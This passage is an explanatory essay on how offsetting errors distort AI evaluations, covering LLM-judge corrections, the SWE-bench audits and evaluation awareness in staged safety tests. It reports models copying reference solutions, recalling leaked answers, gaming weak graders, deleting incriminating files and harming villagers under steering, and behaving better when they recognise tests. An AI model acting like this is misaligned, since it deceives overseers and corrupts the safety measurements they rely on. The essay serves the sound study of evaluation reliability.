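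The figures were reversed because the team had accidentally swapped the two groups when changing their codes from 1 and 2 to 0 and 1 during data preparation. Patients in the programme had actually averaged 1.40 visits. The investigators discovered the mistake when they went back to the data after publication, and in 2019 *JAMA* retracted the article and replaced it with a corrected version that reached the opposite conclusion.

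Swapping the labels changes the sign of the difference but not its size or statistical significance, so the false result looked as convincing as the true one. People had also hoped for this result, so they had little reason to search for a bug. Unlike the recorded INRs, though, it would have failed any comparison with the right answer. A table of the old codes against the new ones, or the nurses' own records of which patients they had helped, would have exposed the reversal before publication.

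## Automated graders whose false passes and false failures offset

The ROCKET AF meter's count of patients in range was fairly accurate only because most of its mistakes offset each other. The same can happen when software grades AI models. A developer who sends a model thousands of requests cannot read every answer, so a program, often a second language model called an LLM judge, grades them. A grader sometimes accepts a wrong answer (a false pass) and sometimes rejects a right one (a false failure). If it makes equal numbers of each mistake, the overall score is exactly right, however many individual verdicts are wrong.

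### The rate at which the errors cancel

Suppose a judge looks for harmful answers. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of harmful answers that it flags. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of harmless answers that it leaves unflagged. If a share θ of all answers is harmful, the judge flags a share

*p* = *Se*·θ + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − θ)

The first term is the harmful answers it catches, and the second is the harmless ones it flags by mistake. Subtracting θ gives the error in the measured rate:

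*p* − θ = (1 − *Sp*)(1 − θ) − (1 − *Se*)·θ

This is the false failures minus the false passes, since a harmful answer passes when the judge misses it. The two are equal when the true rate is

θ* = (1 − *Sp*) / ((1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*))

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same result for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Any judge that makes mistakes has exactly one true rate of correct answers, θ*, at which its false passes and false failures cancel out. The measured rate is too high when the true rate is below θ* and too low when the true rate is above it.

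A judge with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 has a θ* of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag the following:

| True rate | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers flagged | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 11.2% |
| 25% | 175 of 250 | 75 of 750 | 25.0% |
| 60% | 420 of 600 | 40 of 400 | 46.0% |

Suppose the developer validates this judge on 1,000 answers, of which people have labelled 250 as harmful. The judge also flags 250, but it misses 75 of the harmful answers and flags 75 harmless ones, so the totals agree despite 150 errors. They agree only at this operating point, the conditions under which the developer validated the judge.

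The developer then uses the judge on a model that gives harmful answers 60% of the time, and retrains the model until the true rate is 2%. The measured rate falls from 46% to 11.2%, a drop of 34.8 points when the real drop is 58. With this judge, any measured difference is 0.6 times the true difference, a factor equal to *Se* + *Sp* − 1. After the retraining, seven out of eight flags are false alarms, and no further improvement in the model could bring the measured rate below 10%. The error before the retraining matters more for safety, because it made the model look 14 points less harmful than it was.

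Adjusting a judge makes it likely that the developer will validate it exactly at θ*. Many judges give each answer a score, and the developer decides how high a score counts as harmful. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more misses. If the developer picks the threshold at which the judge's total matches the human total, the errors cancel on the validation set by construction. Comparing the verdicts one by one would reveal the 150 mistakes, and so would repeating the validation on a set with far fewer harmful answers.

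### Correcting the measured rate

If the developer knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for *p* can be solved for the true rate:

θ = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For the retrained model it gives (0.112 − 0.1)/0.6 = 0.02, which is right.

People have to estimate *Se* and *Sp* from a sample of answers with human labels, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected rate when harm is rare. If the developer overestimates the specificity as 0.92, the corrected rate is 5.2% instead of 2%. If the estimate is 0.88, the corrected rate is −1.4%, which is impossible. Errors of this size are common even with 200 labelled harmless answers, because the standard error of the specificity is about 2 percentage points.

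The correction becomes useless as *Se* + *Sp* approaches 1. A judge with *Se* + *Sp* = 1 flags harmful and harmless answers equally often, so its flags carry no information about the true rate. If the sum is 1.05, a 1-point error in the measured rate becomes a 20-point error in the corrected rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the corrected rate, which has (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)² in its denominator.

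They also prove that an alternative called prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance. In the basic version, people label a random sample of the answers under test, subtract the human rate on that sample from the judge's rate on it, and then subtract this difference from the judge's rate on all the answers. This method needs no estimate of *Se* or *Sp*, but it needs human labels for the model under test. A developer who reused the old validation set, where the judge's total was exactly right, would subtract zero and report 11.2% for the retrained model. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the true rate has changed, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not.

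Even with enough human labels to use prediction-powered inference or Rogan–Gladen, the developer might get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Suppose people label 200 random answers from the retrained model, and the judge marks an unlimited number. The standard error is about 1 point for a simple count of the human labels, 2.2 points for basic prediction-powered inference and 3.6 points for Rogan–Gladen. A refined version of prediction-powered inference avoids most of this loss of precision by giving a poor judge little weight. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For all seven, a direct count of the human labels would have been more precise than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, a fairly small judge was already good enough to be worth correcting.

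In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of a small number of labels by estimating the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. They allow the error rates to vary only within a range that the labels make plausible, which adds some bias but reduces the variance. Their basic method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, and a version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately lowered it by up to about 30%. Both still need labels that represent the model under test.

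### When a judge grades two models differently

Human labels are expensive, so it is tempting to measure a judge's sensitivity and specificity once and then use the results for every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. Two different judges produced these estimates of its lead, in percentage points:

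| Judge | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | Prediction-powered, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, *Se* + *Sp* − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The judges underrated Gemma and overrated Qwen, so the errors added together when the two models were compared.

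The shared correction increased the error because it divides the difference between the two measured rates by a single value of *Se* + *Sp* − 1. For any judge better than chance, that value is between 0 and 1, so the division enlarges the difference and cannot change which model is ahead. The confidence intervals for the corrected differences also excluded zero, which made the wrong answer look certain. Separate labels for each model gave the right winner but overstated its lead by about 9 or 10 points.

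Fiedler recommends calculating *Se* + *Sp* − 1 for each model before sharing a correction, and treating a large difference between models as a warning. A small difference is not enough to justify sharing, and on mathematics questions the shared correction failed even though the difference was within the margin of error. One reason for caution is that changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out in the sum. Suppose the harmful-answer judge has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 on one model, but 0.8 and 0.8 on another. *Se* + *Sp* − 1 is 0.6 for both. If each model gives harmful answers 25% of the time, the judge flags 25% of the first model's answers and 35% of the second's, and a correction based on the first model turns the 35% into 42%. Fiedler also recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, which would reveal the change.

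### Choosing a judge by its net error

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) chose an LLM judge partly because its errors offset each other. Ravikumar asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often they recommended something missing from the catalogue. Because titles vary in wording, the judge decided whether each recommended item matched a catalogue entry. A person checked 201 items and found that the judge had accepted 8 that were not in the catalogue and rejected 16 that were. These 24 errors therefore lowered the measured share of recommended items in the catalogue by only 8/201, or 4 percentage points.

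Ravikumar preferred this judge to simpler matching rules because its net error was small. That is a reasonable criterion for estimating an average, and Ravikumar acknowledges that it does not make individual verdicts reliable. But the error rates and net errors published for each catalogue imply the following breakdown:

| Catalogue | Items checked | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Share wrong | Net error |
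|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 43 | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.3 points |
| Yelp (businesses) | 80 | 0 | 6 | 7.5% | −7.5 points |
| Amazon (toys) | 78 | 8 | 9 | 21.8% | −1.3 points |

The judge had its smallest net error on toys, where it was wrong most often. It accepted about 76% of the toys that were in the catalogue and rejected about 80% of those that were not. At those rates, its false passes and false failures cancel when about 45% of the recommended toys are in the catalogue, and the person checking found that 47% were.

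The average for toys is therefore about right, but the differences between models are too small. By the judge's count, the four models recommended missing toys between 49.3% and 61.0% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen correction widens this range to 44.4%–65.4%, so the judge's figures understated the gap between the best and worst models by nearly half.

For films, the correction gives three of the four models a negative rate of missing titles. Ravikumar points out that the sample contained only three titles missing from the catalogue. The judge's one wrong rejection among 40 real films is enough to explain the negative rates. Because of that error, the correction assumes that the judge wrongly rejects 2.5% of real films, and three of the models had measured rates of missing titles below 2.5%.

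### A gate that flagged nothing

No correction can help when a grader never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic gate was supposed to flag conversations in which the agent failed, but it flagged none in one batch of 100 simulated conversations. A human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in that batch, such as mishandling a customer's confirmation of an order or losing track of what was in the cart.

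When the measured rate is zero, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives (*Sp* − 1)/(*Se* + *Sp* − 1), which is zero or negative for any judge better than chance. A reader who knows only that the gate flagged nothing cannot tell whether the agent performed very well or the gate is unable to detect failures.

The gate was useless because nobody had connected it to the scores that an LLM judge gave each conversation. It responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed all 220. The judge's scoring form also had no suitable category for such notes, only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about carts and order confirmations, the judge filed 113 under brand voice.

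Every one of these errors made the agent look better, so they did not offset each other. Connecting the judge to the gate would at least produce a signal that people could correct, but they would first have to find out how many of the 125 notes were false alarms. The human count is also uncertain. When two people independently reviewed another 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9.

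### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

Some graders use fixed tests instead of an LLM judge. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI, gives a model a real software project and a description of a change that the project's developers made. The model writes its own version of the change, and hidden tests determine whether that version passes. The public part of the benchmark contains 731 tasks.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* links such scores to safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also began tracking the benchmark to inform safety discussions, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. For safety decisions and discussions, a false failure is usually worse than a false pass because it hides something the model can do.

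OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026. After the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, OpenAI audited the tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these several times, running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five experienced software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. On 8 July it withdrew its recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

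OpenAI sorted the flaws into four types:

- **Overly strict tests** demand details that the instructions do not mention, so they reject code that works.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model towards the wrong behaviour.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so incomplete work can pass.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for a single space, while the hidden test expected two. A model that followed the instructions would fail.

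The first three flaws mainly cause false failures, while low coverage causes false passes and so raises scores. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents did so in only 4.1%. The audit counts flawed tasks, not wrong verdicts, so it does not show whether scores are too high or too low overall. Scores would fall if Scale AI repaired only the low-coverage tests and rise if it repaired only the strict ones.

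The best score shows that models often pass broken tasks. The top model scored 80.3%, passing 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers are right, only 482 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents found fewer broken tasks, but their count still implies at least 56 such passes. Low-coverage tests could account for about 69 of the 105, or 30 of the 56. In the remaining 26 to 36 tasks, the model passed despite a flaw that should have made it harder for a correct solution to pass. It may have guessed the missing detail, remembered the original code or found a copy of it.

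### Datacurve's error rates

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve published estimates of how often the tests in SWE-bench Pro misgrade solutions. It drew 30 tasks at random and had 10 model configurations attempt each one three times, for 900 trials. An LLM judge then decided whether each attempt solved the problem. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve's website lists 8% and 25%.

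Datacurve had an interest in the result, because it published the estimates to promote DeepSWE, its rival benchmark, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. It has released DeepSWE and the trial records, so others can check its work. The LLM judge is a bigger problem, because it may miss the same errors as the models whose code it checks. If it wrongly approves faulty code that the tests rejected, that correct rejection is counted as a false failure.

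The percentages can also be read in two ways. VentureBeat reports that 32% of all verdicts were wrong, which makes sense only if the 8.5% of false passes and the 24% of false failures are both shares of all trials, since they add up to 32.5%. Its description most naturally suggests that the tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones, but the overall error rate would then be a weighted average of the two and could not exceed 24%.

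If the rates are shares of correct and of wrong solutions, the tests have a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.915, where θ is now the share of solutions that are correct. The errors then cancel at

θ* = 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.24) ≈ 26%

The best score at the start of the eight months, 23.3%, was close to the score at which false passes and false failures cancel out. It would correspond to a true rate of about 22%, so the benchmark would have looked accurate. As models improved, false failures would have outnumbered false passes, and a model that really solved 60% of the tasks would have scored 49%.

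If the rates are shares of all trials, the average score in the sample was 15.5 points too low, and θ* depends on how many solutions were correct. For example, if 60% were correct, the tests rejected 40% of the correct solutions and accepted 21% of the wrong ones, so θ* is 35%.

On the first reading, a perfect model would score 76%, because the tests would reject 24% of its correct solutions. On the second, the tests rejected at least 24% of correct solutions, so a perfect model would score 76% or lower. But the best observed score was 80.3%, so if Datacurve's estimates are accurate, the error rates cannot be the same for all models.

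Sampling error could also explain the conflict. The estimates come from only 30 tasks, and if a false failure depends mostly on the task, the standard error of the 24% estimate is about 8 points. A true rate just below 20% would remove the conflict.

The models' behaviour is better evidence that the error rates vary. The test environment contained the project's full history, including the original developers' solution. Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 looked up that solution in more than 12% of the trials it reviewed. These lookups accounted for about 18% of Opus 4.7's passes and about 25% of Opus 4.6's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never looked it up. Copied code passes even tests that require the developers' own function names, so a model that copies suffers fewer false failures than one that writes its own solution. A single correction for all models would therefore be wrong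 here, as it was for the biology questions. In June, the analysis firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index because of the copying, and the ranking of the leading models changed.

### Opposed flaws in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro to replace SWE-bench Verified. The older benchmark has 500 tasks and two flaws that push its scores in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most were tests that required particular details of the code or checked for features that the task description did not mention.

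That is 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, so a reader might conclude that models could already solve almost all the fair tasks.

But some of the answers were also in the models' training data, since the tasks come from public software projects that AI developers commonly train on. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original solution or details of the task word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

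In that task, the test would have rejected a sensible solution, but GPT-5.2 passed because it remembered the missing detail. If it could have solved a fairly written version of the task, the two errors offset each other and the pass correctly reflects its ability. If not, the pass is undeserved, but the score is the same either way.

Correcting only one flaw would again be misleading. An equally skilled model trained without the leaked solutions might fail all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks and score 6.2 points lower, which would look like a loss of ability. If the developer repaired only the tests, the original model's score would probably rise, and some passes would still come from memory.

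Even the direction of the benchmark's error depends on what the score is meant to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three of the software projects whether they would accept AI-written code that had passed the tests. They would have rejected about half of it, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected the original human solutions. The adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The maintainers also reviewed code that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of those tasks.

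This is consistent with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct code, because the two groups used different samples and standards. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and its engineers asked whether the tests were fair. The maintainers also rejected working code for poor style or for breaking something else. When SWE-bench Verified is used to measure whether code works, its false passes and false failures partly cancel. They barely cancel when it is used to measure whether a maintainer would accept the code, because nearly all the errors METR found by that standard were false passes.

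## Behaviour tests that the model recognises as tests

GPT-5.2 passed at least one unfair coding test because it remembered a detail that the instructions left out. A model can also recognise that a situation is staged, and it may then act differently than it would in real use. If it does, even a perfect grader will give a misleading score.

Developers test models in staged situations because they cannot wait for a deployed model to destroy evidence or sabotage research. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model works for a company and has been sharing the company's proprietary techniques with students. The model learns from company emails that a compliance scan could uncover this, and that a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a record. The developer runs many such scenarios, and a person or another model reads the transcripts and marks those in which the model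 misbehaved. The share marked is the misbehaviour rate, which is meant to estimate how often the model would misbehave in comparable situations in deployment.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It tends to lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, because a model that recognises a test of its honesty has a reason to be honest. Other errors raise the rate. The scenario may put the model under contrived pressure that it would rarely meet in real use, and the grader may mark harmless actions as misbehaviour.

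### A correct rate from two large errors

Suppose a model would misbehave in 4% of comparable real situations. The test scenario threatens to replace the model and offers only one easy way out, so the model misbehaves in 10% of the runs that it takes to be real. It recognises 60% of runs as tests and behaves well in all of those. If *a* is the share of runs it recognises and *q* is its misbehaviour rate in the rest, the measured rate is

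*m* = (1 − *a*)·*q* = 0.4 × 10% = 4%

The pressure adds 6 points, recognition removes 6, and the result is exactly right. It stops being right when the developer tests a new model that recognises 90% of runs:

| | Old model | New model | Worse new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs recognised, of 1,000 | 600 | 900 | 900 |
| Misbehaviour in the other runs | 40 of 400 | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Measured rate | 4% | 1% | 2% |
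| Deployment rate | 4% | 4% | 8% |

The new model behaves just like the old one in deployment, but its measured rate of misbehaviour is only a quarter as high. The worse model's measured rate is half the old model's, even though it misbehaves twice as often in deployment.

The change could be hidden by a grader that also flags well-behaved runs. If it flags 3% of the new model's well-behaved runs, it adds about 30 false alarms to the 10 real cases, and the measured rate returns to 4%. A developer who reads the 40 flagged transcripts will find the false alarms and fix the grader. The measured rate then falls to 1%, which is further from the true rate.

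Removing only the recognition would also mislead. If the old model never recognised the test but still faced the contrived pressure, its measured rate would be 10%, two and a half times the true rate.

### Training against covert actions

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from a user. The training reduced the measured rate of covert actions, but it also made the models recognise tests more often, which could explain the fall as well as better behaviour could.

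The researchers tested whether recognition affected behaviour by editing the reasoning that the models wrote before acting. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding or removing passages about being in a test changed the rate of covert actions, so recognition was influencing the measured rate.

If training also makes a model recognise more tests, the measured results can greatly exaggerate a real improvement. Suppose that before training a model recognises 20% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the rest, which gives a measured rate of 8%. After training it recognises 80% and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, which gives 1%. The measured rate has fallen by a factor of eight, although misbehaviour in the unrecognised tests has only halved.

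The edits to the reasoning are evidence of one error, but showing that another error offset it would require a comparison with deployment. The effect of the edits may also depend on the model. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

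Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often generated text during tests identifying the situation as a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low deception rates. Anthropic's researchers tried to remove this recognition to see how the model's behaviour would change.

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. A direction in the space of possible activations can correspond to a concept, and researchers can push the activations towards or away from it while the model writes, which they call steering. Anthropic took some directions from a tool that splits activations into interpretable features, including one it labelled "Fake or suspicious content". Anthropic found other directions by comparing the model's activations on paired sentences, such as one describing a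 simulated test conversation and one describing an ordinary conversation. It then steered the model's activations away from each direction in turn.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports the results on three sets of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Runs mentioning a test | Misbehaviour, unmodified | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed | Misbehaviour, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
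| 100 invented temptations | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on direction | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

These experiments are ablations that remove the model's recognition of the test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research interpreted the results the same way in a talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, as the pattern one would expect from ablating a feature that affects behaviour.

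Recognising tests made Sonnet 4.5 look better on the invented temptations, where removing the most effective direction eliminated most of its advantage over Sonnet 4. On research sabotage, the advantage barely shrank. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also improved. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 supports this conclusion. It mentioned tests less often than the final version, yet under suppression it misbehaved more, sometimes more than Sonnet 4. However, Sonnet 4 ran without suppression, so recognising tests may have lowered its misbehaviour rates too. If so, the comparison understates how much Sonnet 4.5 improved.

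The researchers also suppressed recognition in 50 longer scenarios in which another model played the user and invented the situation. Suppressing several of the directions made the model behave worse, mostly by going along with harmful instructions. In one scenario, the unmodified model called the situation a test and declined to take part. With the "Fake or suspicious content" direction suppressed, the model kept a mine at full production after learning that the runoff was poisoning villagers.

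The experiments show only one of the two errors, and the rate measured under suppression is not an estimate of the deployment rate. Suppression leaves the contrived pressure in place, as in the old model's hypothetical 10%. Sonnet 4.5 might misbehave in 9% of such temptations if it took them all to be real, and still almost never misbehave in deployment, where temptations are milder. The reported 0% would be roughly right because the two errors offset each other. If the scenarios were realistic, the 0% would be badly wrong. Anthropic's experiments cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and the company wrote that even a perfect understanding of contrived tests would not be enough.

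### Whether suppression disturbs the model

Steering a model's activations strongly can damage the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one model returned empty responses at some steering strengths. Milder damage might weaken a model's judgement without garbling its text, and the extra misbehaviour would then not come from a change in whether the model recognises the test.

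Anthropic's main reply was a control condition that pushed the model just as hard along ten random features. These also reduced talk of tests, but by less, and they produced no misbehaviour. If each feature was run on all 100 temptations, that is no misbehaviour in 1,000 runs. The researchers also excluded garbled transcripts. In the longer scenarios, the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features.

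Luck is a poor explanation for the 9% result, even though it is the highest of many and the researchers chose steering strengths that made the effects as large as possible. If any steering of this strength caused misbehaviour in 1% of runs, the chance of eight or more cases in 100 would be below 1 in 100,000.

The control is incomplete because the random pushes matched the strength of the features but not that of the directions from paired sentences, which varied in strength. One of those directions produced the best-known example, in which the model deleted the incriminating files without discussing the decision. That lack of discussion is unusual when this model misbehaves without a push. Anthropic considered that the push might have degraded the model's reasoning or made it simply take every available action.

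Comparison with random features also cannot rule out that a direction represents something besides test recognition. Anthropic thought this unlikely because its paired sentences do not mention good or bad behaviour. The problem seems more serious for "Fake or suspicious content", because a less suspicious model might comply with any dubious request, even outside a test.

Unmodified runs avoid the problem of damage. Anthropic ran the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 ten times on each of the 100 temptations. Among runs that did not mention a test, the strength of the recognition features predicted whether the model would misbehave, but explained only a small part of the variation. This supports the steering result but does not show that the effect is large.

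Researchers can also try steering on a model whose deployment behaviour they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of research notes, describes training models to act differently in tests and in deployment. Steering made them show their deployment behaviour in test conditions, so the method can work, at least for a difference deliberately trained into the model.

### How results have moved since

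Anthropic repeated the suppression experiments on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Hua reports that suppression again reduced talk of tests but had little effect on misbehaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on scenarios that resembled its own tests, and Hua tentatively guesses that the newer model relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

The suppression may also have been too weak. Hua pointed out that Anthropic steered only one layer of the model and never fully eliminated its mentions of tests. Another researcher replied that even eliminating them would prove little, because steering might stop a model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognising one. If the model still recognised the tests, a null result is only weak evidence that recognition doesn't affect its behaviour.

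The April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview seem mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models, but that this awareness had so far produced "only modest behavioral effects".

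*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered an open-weight model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, towards and away from recognising that it was being tested. Steering towards recognition cut its measured self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, while steering away left the bias almost unchanged. The unmodified model probably had little recognition to suppress, since only 0.8% of its responses contained words suggesting awareness. Recognition can evidently lower this model's score, but it had little effect on the original measurement.

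Recognition appears to be rising in the latest figures. Anthropic uses an automated investigator to examine its models' internals during tests for cases where awareness shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers cannot use the 43% figure to correct the misbehaviour rate.

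*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that measured an effect in Claude Fable 5.2. The model worked on a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Some runs opened with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
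| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model's cheating rate is 23 points lower than the older model's without the line and 46 points lower with it. A benchmark labelled as a test would therefore have doubled the apparent improvement. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, used a single environment for this comparison and calls the results very tentative.

Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws, and peralice suspects that it games weak graders about as often as Claude Opus 5.5 does. But it cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on peralice's set of tempting scenarios. This again suggests that recognising the tests lowered its cheating rate on them, with no second error to offset the effect.

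The grader was right about the few runs it marked as cheating. peralice read them and at first took the marks for false alarms, because the model's explanation was convincing. A closer look showed that the numbers in that explanation didn't match the model's code. A quick fix to the grader would have removed real cases of cheating.

### Tests in which models behave worse

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) provides the best evidence for errors that raise the measured rate of misbehaviour. It compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The models were carrying out long tasks and had to respond properly to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, so the measured rate was too high overall, even though recognising the tests may have lowered it.

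Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect. Correct and incorrect purposes shifted success in opposite directions. The gap between tests and production was also widest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a model might mistake a safety test for a test of persistence and continue despite a warning that it would have heeded in real use.

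This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing two opposed errors in one test. Some runs may look too good because the model guesses the test's purpose correctly, and others too bad because it guesses wrongly, so the average partly hides both errors. They did not cancel, because the overall result was too pessimistic for every model. That could change with a new model that stopped misreading the tests, since its score would improve even if its behaviour in production stayed the same.

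The finding may also explain why a single line affected Fable 5.2 so much. peralice's line announced a test and described the benchmark as measuring the agent's behaviour, which is close to telling the model the test's correct purpose.

A model may also misbehave because it believes the situation is fake and nobody would be harmed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates activations into words. In some transcripts where the model behaved well, the tool's output suggested that it had recognised a test without saying so. In others, the output suggested that the model thought the environment was fake and that somebody was testing whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Anthropic looked mainly at an early version of the model and at transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases do not show which response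 is more common, but they do show that even the direction of the error can vary from run to run.

### Recognition that models do not mention

If a developer tries to correct for recognition by dropping every run in which the model mentions a test, the corrected rate depends on how often the model mentions the tests it recognises. If the old model in the worked example always mentioned them, 40 cases would remain in 400 runs, and the contrived pressure would push the rate up to 10%. If it mentioned only 100 of the 600 tests it recognised, the rate would be 40 in 900, or 4.4%.

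Models can become less talkative as they get better at recognising tests. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Claude Opus:

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Unprompted remarks alone would suggest that recognition had fallen by almost 80%, but by the other measure it had more than tripled. Asking can also mislead, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model did not have while working.

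Reading the activations does not yet solve the problem. Heidari and colleagues could use the activations of all six open-weight models they studied to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations. But the strength of that signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction predicted this at least as well.

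Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case where they would know whether the model had recognised a test. They trained an open-weight model to add a section sign (§) to its response whenever it recognised one, but not to mention the test in words. None of the ten simple classifiers and two more elaborate methods they tried on the model's activations could reliably predict the sign. The sign was less reliable in scenarios where the model acts as an agent. On one set built to tempt agents into misbehaviour, it appeared in only 0.4% of runs, even with a statement in the prompt that this was an evaluation. The results are therefore more informative about question-and-answer tests than about staged temptations.

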